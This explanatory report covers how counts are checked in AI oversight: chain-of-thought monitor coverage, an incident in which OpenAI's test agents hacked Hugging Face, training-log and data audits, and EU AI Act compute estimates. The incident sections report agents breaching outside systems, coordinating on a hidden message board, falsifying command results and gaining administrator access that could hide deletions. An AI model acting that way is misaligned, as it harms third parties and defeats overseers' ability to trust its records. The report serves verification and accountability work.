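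Dividing the monitor's total by the gateway's gives the true coverage only if the monitor's rows are all distinct and all match a gateway request. If 300 of the 47,520 were repeats, the monitor would have covered 47,220 requests, or 98.4%. The length of the window also matters, because 99% coverage over a whole day could mean that the monitor worked perfectly but was switched off for about 14 minutes, or that it missed one request in every hundred throughout the day. The 480 missed requests could be one from each of 480 agent sessions or the entire activity of a single agent.

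### What OpenAI claimed in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a security incident its agents had caused the month before. In it, the company says it is expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning and its actions, with the goal of "covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". OpenAI says the monitoring now covers reinforcement learning and evaluations for its frontier models, as well as its internal coding agents.

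The report does not give the percentage of this goal that OpenAI has reached or explain the denominator. A "workload" could be an experiment with thousands of agents or a single agent's session. If the largest of 100 experiments is the only one unmonitored, coverage is 99% by experiment but may be far lower by session.

The choice of denominator mattered in the incident itself. OpenAI says its monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, where the incident occurred. Even complete coverage of internal coding would have missed those agents. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached another company's systems. This claim concerns whether the monitor would recognise the behaviour, and it holds only for sessions that reach the monitor.

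OpenAI could probably get a total count of agent runs from records it already has. According to its report, a container service gave each run in the research environment its own isolated container. OpenAI could compare the number of containers the service started with the number of sessions in the monitor's log. The comparison would need rules for counting containers that restart, and a separate count for agents whose tools run elsewhere.

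### The counts from July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work alone, but many exchanged messages through a shared internal service that investigators called a message board. Several organisations then published numbers about the incident.

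The most detailed counts come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR and Redwood both host the report, so the figures that the press attributes to each are the same count. Hugging Face's figure has a different source and a different unit. Dubach calculates it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* by adding up the company's daily totals.

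| Published by | Count | Records behind it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | About 1,200 agents on the message board | Agent transcripts supplied by OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood | Over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board supplied by OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood | About 700 agents in the attack | An AI model's labels on the same transcripts |
| Hugging Face | 17,613 actions, rounded to about 17,600 | Hugging Face's own investigation |
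| OpenAI | No total for agents, messages or actions | None given |

OpenAI's report contains smaller counts, such as 41 Hugging Face machines on which agents ran code. It also says that responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Neither figure can confirm any of the totals in the table, because those count agents, messages and actions rather than machines or repositories.

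**Agents.** OpenAI found the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's name in runs dated 7 to 13 July. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, or 1,196 in all. Wijk and colleagues don't explain their figure of "roughly 1200" agents, but it presumably comes from this search. If so, it may include agents that only read the board. The roughly 1200 are also a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that the experiments launched.

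The figure of 700 depends on judgement as well as a search. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag attacks on Hugging Face and any work that clearly supported those attacks, such as looking for exposed passwords. An agent could therefore count as a participant without ever contacting Hugging Face. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators say they could not rule out deception in its analysis.

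The copy of the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1,200,597 began with the letters agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After joining the fragments, the investigators estimated that there were 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages, and a few thousand they could not classify with confidence.

Their table of message types doesn't quite match this account, because its categories other than files and unclassified entries add up to 70,677, not 63,000. Leaving out automated logs and coordination messages would remove exactly 7,000, leaving 63,677, but the report doesn't say whether this explains the difference. The headline figure of "over 70,000" holds either way.

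The investigators built a separate database from what agents wrote and read in their transcripts. It has about 110,000 messages, which they think is too high, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post. Counts for this one board therefore range from just over 70,000 messages and files to 1.2 million entries, depending on the unit and the record.

**Actions.** Dubach dates the first action that Hugging Face recovered to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The average of about 25 actions per agent (17,600 actions divided by 700 agents) is not meaningful, because some of the agents may have taken no action that Hugging Face could record, and because the result depends on what Hugging Face counted as one action.

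### A coverage check that changed the evidence

The investigators used the message board to test whether they had enough transcripts. Each message should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so they picked messages at random and looked for the matching transcripts. Coverage here is the share of sampled messages found in a transcript.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity. The investigators had warned in their draft that they could be missing important events.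 OpenAI invited them back and gave them the 1,196 transcripts described above.

With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. They attributed 6 more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and found no author for 1. (Their detailed table lists 7 messages attributed without an exact action, for a total of 101, so one message may appear in two rows.) They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because some were incomplete. Attributing 99 of 100 messages to these agents gives a best estimate of 99%, but a sample of that size is also compatible with a true share of about 95%.

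The check worked because different mechanisms produced the two records. OpenAI's logging produced each agent's transcript, and the shared service stored the agent's messages. When a transcript was missing, the messages were still in the service and appeared to have no author.

The two records were less independent in other ways. OpenAI supplied both, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems. The agents could also affect both. At least 96 transcripts contained command results that agents had falsified, only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator access to the service that stored the board by 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted messages without being detected.

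The board was not the only channel, as OpenAI's 311 repositories suggest, and Wijk and colleagues also found messages elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the copied part held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through that service. The investigators found this plausible but did not examine it carefully, and they do not explain how OpenAI measured the total.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt (2026) both give the period as 7 to 13 July. The joint report says the period officially began on 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Extending the count to 19 July, when the copy ends, would add only 694 files and 389 classified messages. Starting the count earlier might matter more, since OpenAI says agents were already leaving each other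 messages in May.

Hugging Face's total is the only published one that comes from records outside OpenAI's control, and it counts something the other reports do not. The two companies compared identifiers rather than totals. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about credentials it had found in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Both investigations had also found the same outside account. These matches were strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same incident, but they could not show whether either had found all of the activity. To check that, the companies would have to match Hugging Face's 17,613 actions against the actions in OpenAI's transcripts and explain those that appear in only one set.

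## Checking training examples against the training log

A checker can also use counts to test a claim about how a developer made a model, for example that the model trained on every item in a dataset once. The checker compares the dataset's list of training examples with the training log. The log normally counts steps rather than examples, so the checker first has to work out how many examples the steps represent.

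### From steps to examples

The global batch size is the number of examples that all the chips together process for one training step. If it stays constant,

examples processed = steps × global batch size

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, for 18,000 steps with 491,520 tokens in each batch. The total was 8.85 billion tokens, just under one pass over their dataset. GPT-2's maximum input is 1,024 tokens, so if every example was that long, each batch held 480 examples and the run processed 8.64 million.

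A batch is often too big for the chips' memory. Under gradient accumulation, each chip processes several smaller micro-batches in turn and adds up the results, and the program updates the weights once at the end. The global batch size is then

micro-batch size × micro-batches per update × copies of the model

Four chips that each hold a copy of the model can reach a batch of 480 if each chip processes 10 micro-batches of 12 examples. If the log counts micro-batches as steps, it shows 180,000 steps for the same run, and a checker who multiplies by 480 gets 86.4 million examples, ten times too many. The number of accumulation steps can also be set incorrectly. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025), a study of bug reports, lists this among the errors users ran into.

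The number of model copies can be much lower than the number of chips, because several chips may share one copy. A hardware test in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) splits each layer of a model between two chips, splits the stack of layers in two, and runs two copies of the model. The test uses eight chips, but a training run with that layout would process only two sets of examples at once. Multiplying the size of one set by eight instead of two would overstate the count by a factor of four.

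### What the dataset's list should predict

For a plain dataset, the expected number of examples in the training log is the length of the list multiplied by the number of passes over it. But models usually train on sequences of a fixed length, and the data pipeline packs several short texts into one sequence to avoid wasting space. If each sequence holds four texts, a list of 1,000,000 texts becomes 250,000 sequences, and a checker who ignores packing would conclude that three quarters of the data never reached the model. Long documents raise the count instead, because the pipeline cuts them into several sequences. An index of the texts in each sequence solves both problems, since the checker can then count texts in both the list and the log.

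When training data comes from several sources, each source needs its own count. Suppose a developer draws 50 million examples, 90% from a web collection of 100 million and 10% from a set of 1 million textbook chapters. The model trains on less than half of the web collection and goes through the textbooks five times. The total would still be 50 million if the program had ignored the textbooks and drawn everything from the web.

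The chips can also process an example without the model learning anything from it. When a model trains on conversations, a loss mask selects the tokens it learns from, and a faulty mask could leave out a whole conversation that the log still counts. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find such faults before a long training run. The system puts every row of several test datasets through the training pipeline and compares the resulting tokens and labels with a reference built from the model's official chat template. A row passes only if its tokens and labels match the reference exactly.

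### Padding and dropping

Differences of a few examples usually come from the data sampler, which divides the dataset among the copies of the model. The distributed sampler in PyTorch, a machine learning framework, gives every copy the same number of examples. By default, it rounds that number up and fills the extra places by repeating examples from the start of its shuffled list. With 1,000,003 examples and eight copies, each copy gets 125,001, so five examples are repeated and the total is 1,000,008. If the developer chooses to drop the tail instead, each copy gets 125,000 and three examples are left out.

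The repeated or missing examples normally change from one pass to the next, because the sampler reshuffles using the pass number as part of its random seed. However, the training program has to give the sampler that number for each pass. Otherwise, according to the PyTorch documentation, the sampler keeps the same order. Over ten passes with the tail dropped, the total is 10,000,000 examples either way, but if the pass number isn't updated, the same three examples are missing every time and the model never trains on them.

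The counts can also differ when the examples don't divide evenly into batches. Suppose each of the eight copies takes 32 examples per step, so the global batch is 256. With padding, each copy has nine examples left after 3,906 full steps. If the program trains on them, the last step has only 72 examples, and multiplying 3,907 steps by 256 gives 1,000,192, which is 184 more than the program processed. If the program drops the incomplete batch, it processes 999,936 examples, and 67 items from the dataset never reach the model.

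These figures follow from the settings, so a checker can calculate them before the run and set the tolerance at zero. The computing grid's 1% tolerance for jobs would allow 10,000 missing examples here.

### Examples read, processed and learned from

Crashes make the count more ambiguous because the chips repeat some steps after each one. The data loader further widens the gap between examples read and examples trained on, because it reads examples from storage before the chips need them.

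The earlier hypothetical run ended at step 100,000 after 39 crashes, each 125 steps after a checkpoint. Suppose its global batch size is 256 and its data loader stays 16 steps ahead of the chips.

| What someone counts | Calculation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples read from storage | (104,875 + 39 × 16) × 256 | 27,007,744 |
| Examples the chips processed | 104,875 × 256 | 26,848,000 |
| Examples that shaped the final weights | 100,000 × 256 | 25,600,000 |

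The dataset's list should match the 25.6 million. The 26.8 million, which includes the repeated steps, is the figure to set against chip-hours.

This calculation assumes that each restart continues with the batch right after the checkpoint, which requires the program to save its position in the data along with the weights. If it loses its position and goes back to the start of the dataset, the model sees the early examples again and may never reach the last ones. If it saves the loader's position instead of the chips', each restart skips the 16 batches (4,096 examples) that the loader had read but the chips hadn't processed, for a total of 159,744 examples over the run. In either case the run still ends at step 100,000, and steps times batch size still gives exactly 25.6 million.

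Wen and colleagues found resumed runs that had lost their position in the data or their step count. In September and October 2026, they tested three training frameworks with five models and found 61 problems of all kinds. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message while the loss kept falling. To test restarts, their system saves a run, resumes it, and compares each process's state after loading with its state right after the save, bit by bit. This catches such faults before a long run starts. Checking a finished run requires a log of which examples went into each step.

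Developers also skip and repeat examples on purpose. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of the Ling models, describes a program that skips the update when the loss suddenly jumps and puts the affected examples back into later batches at random. The chips process those examples at least twice, but the first attempt has no effect on the weights. When the loss becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of a failed calculation), ByteDance's engineers first test the hardware. If they find no faulty machine, they retry the work and then roll the run back to an earlier state, both of which repeat some examples.

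### Four missing chunks in Amber

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to compare the planned data with the data used in training. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 open models from 2021 to 2023 and lists only six with a data sequence that others can reproduce. Two of the six are from the LLM360 team itself. For one of them, the 6.7-billion-parameter Amber, the team released the code, data, training logs and 360 checkpoints.

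Amber's dataset combines seven sources. Their rounded token counts add up to 1,259.11 billion and the stated total is 1,259.13 billion, a gap small enough for rounding to explain. The team shuffled all the text together and split it evenly into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens. Each batch had 2,240 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so one pass through the data should take about 274,500 steps. At the team's measured speed of 582,400 tokens a second, that is 25 days of uninterrupted computing. An outsider could therefore check the plan against both the step count and the cluster's job log.

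Neither comparison would have revealed that the team replaced four chunks with repeats of others during the run. The four chunks produced a NaN loss, and the team skipped them, intending to come back to them later. When the chunks failed again at other points in training, the team trained on the first four chunks a second time to complete the planned schedule.

| | Planned | Trained | Difference |
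|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, counting repeats | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Tokens, counting repeats | 1,259 billion | 1,259 billion | 0 |
| Different chunks | 360 | 356 | 4 |
| Second passes over a chunk | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The net difference is 0 and the gross difference is 8 chunks. About 14 billion tokens, or 1.1% of the dataset, are missing from the training behind the final weights. Counting by source would not have helped much, because each chunk is a random sample of the same mixture, so the repeated chunks have almost the same proportions of web pages, code and books as the missing ones. Finding the difference requires comparing chunk numbers. The missing chunks probably had little effect on the model's abilities, but they matter to anyone who uses the published data to test whether Amber memorised a particular document, because Amber never learned from the copies in those chunks.

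### Counting affected training episodes

Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of examples to check against, because the model trains on its own attempts. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in an environment, which consists of a task and the code that scores the result. A developer who discovers a fault in some environments can still count the episodes it affected.

Anthropic gives such a figure in its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of episodes, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of scoring. Anthropic traced the error to three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error occurred in training two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,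 but the passage gives no percentage for either.

The passage also doesn't explain how Anthropic counted. The fault was confined to particular environments, so engineers could have added up the episodes that ran in them. That count would be right only if the log recorded the version of the scoring code used for each episode, because an environment might have been faulty for only part of the run.

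The share of training affected by a fault also depends on whether it is counted in episodes, environments or tokens. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* gives the share as 8% of training episodes in its introduction, but an appendix refers to "the 8% of environments that were buggy". Those two shares could be far apart if some environments ran many more episodes than others. The share of tokens could also differ. If 80,000 of a million episodes had the fault and averaged 50,000 tokens, while the rest averaged 10,000, the fault would affect 8% of episodes but about 30% of tokens.

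Redwood Research argues that a person who knew what to look for would probably have caught the error by reading 100 random inputs to the scoring code. If 8% of inputs have the fault, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. Reading 100 samples is much less likely to catch a rare fault. An earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, so 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. A 95% chance would take at least about 30,000 samples.

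Those rare cases came near the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks they could still have affected the model's behaviour, so it suggests focusing some of the checks there. It also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

### Auditing a developer's training data

So far, the checker has been able to trust the log. A regulator or customer has to consider that a developer might have written a false log to match an approved dataset. Choi and colleagues designed a protocol for this situation. The developer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints that it saved during the run. The auditor could repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original, so the protocol relies on cheaper tests:

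1. The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of one example produces an entirely different order, which makes it very hard to find another dataset afterwards that fits the same weights.
2. The auditor tests the checkpoints for memorisation. Right after a model trains on a segment of the data, it does unusually well on the examples in that segment.
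3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints. An unusually large move is suspicious.
4. The auditor retrains a few segments and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

The memorisation test can put a limit on omissions. For each example, the auditor measures how much the model's memorisation of it rose during the segment, and does the same for examples that the model has never trained on. The auditor then picks a low threshold. Let *v* be the share of unseen examples below the threshold and *f* the share of the segment's claimed examples below it. If the developer secretly skipped a fraction *κ* of the segment, the skipped examples behave like unseen ones, so

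*f* ≥ *κv*, and therefore *κ* ≤ *f* / *v*

If 10% of unseen examples and 2% of the claimed ones fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most 20% of the claimed examples. Choi and colleagues tested this limit on GPT-2 with 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment left out, using only 1% of the training data for the test. Across 20 random seeds, the limit consistently separated complete segments from those with even small omissions. A high limit doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

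Undeclared additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of examples that are not on the list. Choi and colleagues added data to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 run, either 50% more from the same source or 5% from a different one. The memorisation test did not detect the additions. But the weights moved further than usual in that segment, and retraining on the declared data gave a measurably different result.

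The auditor still has to choose which segments to retrain. If the developer had added data to 9 of the 18 segments, retraining three at random would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one segment had added data, the chance would be 17%. A developer could also leave out declared examples to make room for the undeclared ones, which keeps the number of examples right and hides the jump in the weights. The omission test would then give the auditor the best chance of detecting the substitution.

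The new tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. This figure excludes any retraining and assumes that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and others used published Pythia models with up to a billion. All of these are far smaller than today's leading models.

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics that they can't prove secure. The protocol misses modest additions in a few segments, so it can't find a copied book or a small set of examples that plants a hidden behaviour. It also requires the developer to reveal its data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

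A developer could also fail the audit through an honest mistake. If Amber's team had handed over the planned order instead of the order it actually used, the four skipped chunks would have looked like deliberate omissions. An auditor therefore also needs the developer's log of restarts and skipped data.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the limits that remained a year later. The protocol doesn't apply when the data is unknown in advance, as in reinforcement learning, so it could not have checked the episodes in Anthropic's case. The confidentiality problem was also still open, as was the question of how a developer could prove that it did *not* use a certain dataset.

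### Proofs and signed receipts

More recent work tries to let an auditor check the record without seeing the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to one dataset, one set of starting weights and one model design. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor then picks steps, and the developer must prove that the committed data and procedure produced the published results.

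If the developer made all of these records, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. The strongest version of the design therefore includes auditor-owned devices that record hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor learns more if it checks more steps. If 1% of the steps used undeclared data, a random sample of 100 steps would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time.

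The paper estimates that the design would add 2–10% to the developer's costs for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has measured the full system. Most of the estimated cost comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, and that part of the estimate is based on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest current models.

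*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. It signs receipts for the chip's work with a private key, which the device erases if anyone tries to open the enclosure. Other devices can combine these receipts into a single claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. The same method could count training examples if each receipt also included the number of examples the chip received and a hash of them.

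Even a perfect receipt would count every example the chips processed, including those that didn't affect the final weights. In the run with 39 crashes, the receipts would add up to 26.8 million examples, and the auditor would need the restart log to work out that only 25.6 million of them shaped the final weights. The total would also miss examples if some of the chips were missing from the auditor's list.

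No such receipts are in use for AI training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that special verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that log their own activity as one of six possible ways to verify an agreement between states. Other methods would work with existing chips, such as intercepting network traffic and re-running declared work. They warn that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, and that insecure chips may need replacing. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closest to ready, since these need no new hardware.

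## Two estimates of training compute under the EU AI Act

Regulators rarely see a developer's training log, but they can ask how much computation went into a model and check whether two ways of calculating it agree. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

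### What providers must report

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and to include the information that demonstrates this. Article 53 and Annex XI, which also apply below the threshold, require technical documentation of the computation used, the training time and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, on request.

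The notified figure may be a forecast, since the two-week notification period can start before training does. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that a provider knows enough to notify once it has committed the chips. Different passages of their study put this point anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training. They suggest a further notification when training ends, so that the regulator could compare the forecast with the result. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

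The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers for breaking them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, explain how to calculate training compute. A provider may use any method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines as it gains experience.

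A 30% margin matters most near the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) is below this range, at 6.74 × 10²⁴.

### Counting from the chips

The guidelines describe two methods. The hardware-based one starts from the chips:

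*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the number of seconds they ran, *H* the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* the average utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. A provider that knows its chip-hours can replace *N* × *L* with chip-hours × 3,600.

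A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits, and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Utilisation has to be measured against the peak for the same format, because multiplying the FP8 peak by a utilisation measured against the BF16 peak would double the estimate. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

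This method covers everything the chips did, including unusual training techniques, but it can't separate different kinds of work on the same chip. Erben and colleagues point out that engineers can't measure utilisation for each process when several share a GPU.

### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method starts from the model's size and its training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

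The formula is meant for large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some, so *P* should be the number of active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and activates 50 billion for each token, using the full trillion would overstate the compute twentyfold. *UberWeb* (2026) calls the formula "the standard approximation" and applies it with active parameters.

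The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates the tokens in a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, so the Commission's guidelines limit the formula to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost every model meets this condition, since one twelfth of a 131,072-token text is only 10,923. The condition probably should refer to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The width of Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384, only 1.5 times 10,923, so the formula is less reliable for texts of this length.

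### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for an outsider to use both formulas. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model.

The architecture-based estimate is 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. The hardware-based estimate also needs a utilisation, and Meta reports three. Training ran at 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips during the final stage, when the texts were much longer. With the lowest, the estimate is

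30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.38 = 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

However, the long-text stage covered only about 800 billion tokens, or 5% of the total. A utilisation of 41% or slightly more is closer to the average for the whole training run and gives an estimate of at least 4.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Two more detailed counts of the model's operations fall between these figures. Erben and colleagues cite 4.06 × 10²⁵, which they calculate is about 6% above the simple formula's result. NVIDIA's test instructions list 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per 8,192-token text. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

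| Method | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed count cited by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's operations per text, scaled to all tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours at 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

The highest estimate is about 25% above the lowest, and all of them are far above the threshold. Downtime could explain part of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include downtime, and the chips did useful work for exactly 90% of them, the estimate at 41% falls to 4.05 × 10²⁵. That is almost the same as the detailed count, though the match may be a coincidence.

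### What the two estimates have in common

The two estimates are less independent than they look, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's architecture. NVIDIA's formula amounts to

*U* = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (*N* × *H*)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels the number of chips and their peak speed:

*C* = *L* × tokens per second × operations per token

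The hardware-based estimate is then also a number of tokens multiplied by the operations per token, so an error in the operations per token affects both estimates. Comparing them still tests whether the running time and speed fit the claimed number of tokens. The comparison would expose a developer who left a third of the data out of *D* but reported its chip-hours honestly.

A regulator can avoid relying on the shared figure by taking the utilisation from other developers' runs. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20–60%. With Llama's chip-hours, this gives 2.2–6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too wide a range to confirm Meta's figure but enough to show that the model crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. Utilisation would have to be below about 9% for the total to fall under it.

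### How large a gap is suspicious

Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator require both estimates from every provider, although the Commission's guidelines ask for only one. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap is smaller, the regulator could ask for the figures behind each estimate.

Honest estimates also differ. In a comparison of 23 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, which the study cites, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study puts the normal maximum at about 2. Under the Commission's 30% margin, two estimates of the same quantity can both be acceptable only if the larger is at most 1.86 times the smaller (1.3 ÷ 0.7). If honest estimates differ by a factor of 2, at least one is outside the margin.

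One of the Commission's examples suggests that honest gaps can be much larger. The guidelines include an unnamed language model, "Model H", with a billion parameters and 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other formula would need 108 trillion training tokens to give that figure, three times as many as any other model in the guidelines' examples. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* gives only 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on 9 trillion tokens. If this is the same model, the estimates differ by a factor of 12. The assumed 50% may be far too high, or the chips may have spent many of those hours on work that the token count leaves out, such as running larger models for the small one to learn from. A tenfold gap is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but not proof of wrongdoing.

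The tenfold limit is also too loose to protect the threshold. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ and avoids the extra duties, while the regulator estimates 4 × 10²⁵. The gap is only 4.4-fold, so it falls within the limit. So would any gap between a report just under the threshold and a true figure below about 10²⁶. For models near the threshold, regulators would do better to ask about every gap that the 30% margin can't explain.

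Erben and colleagues suggest combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. For Llama's 3.8 and 4.2 × 10²⁵ this gives 4.0 × 10²⁵. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller estimate, which can matter when the two are on opposite sides of the threshold. For 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ it gives 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, whereas the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10²⁵.

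### Energy figures and cloud records

Erben and colleagues also propose checks against other records. The regulator could infer the chip-hours from the energy used in training and put them into the hardware formula. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the chips alone would use about 21.6 gigawatt-hours over Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours.

This check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. The model card for Llama 3.1 gives greenhouse gas emissions for three models of very different sizes, and all three work out at about 0.29 kg of CO₂ equivalent per GPU-hour. Meta apparently calculated the emissions from the GPU-hours, so the emissions figures can't confirm the GPU-hours. Because Annex XI accepts an estimate of energy use, a provider could comply with an energy figure that was also calculated from GPU-hours.

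When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has better evidence because it knows from billing which hardware the developer had and for how long. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation gives a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. A customer that had tens of thousands of connected chips for months probably ran a large one. A developer could still avoid this check by splitting the work among several providers.

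The legal obstacles are harder. Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives regulators access to cloud providers' data, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version in which the developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. Neither version would have helped much with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta trained it on its own clusters with its own scheduler. In a case like this, the regulator would need an account of every chip-hour in the developer's data centres.

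### What counts toward the total

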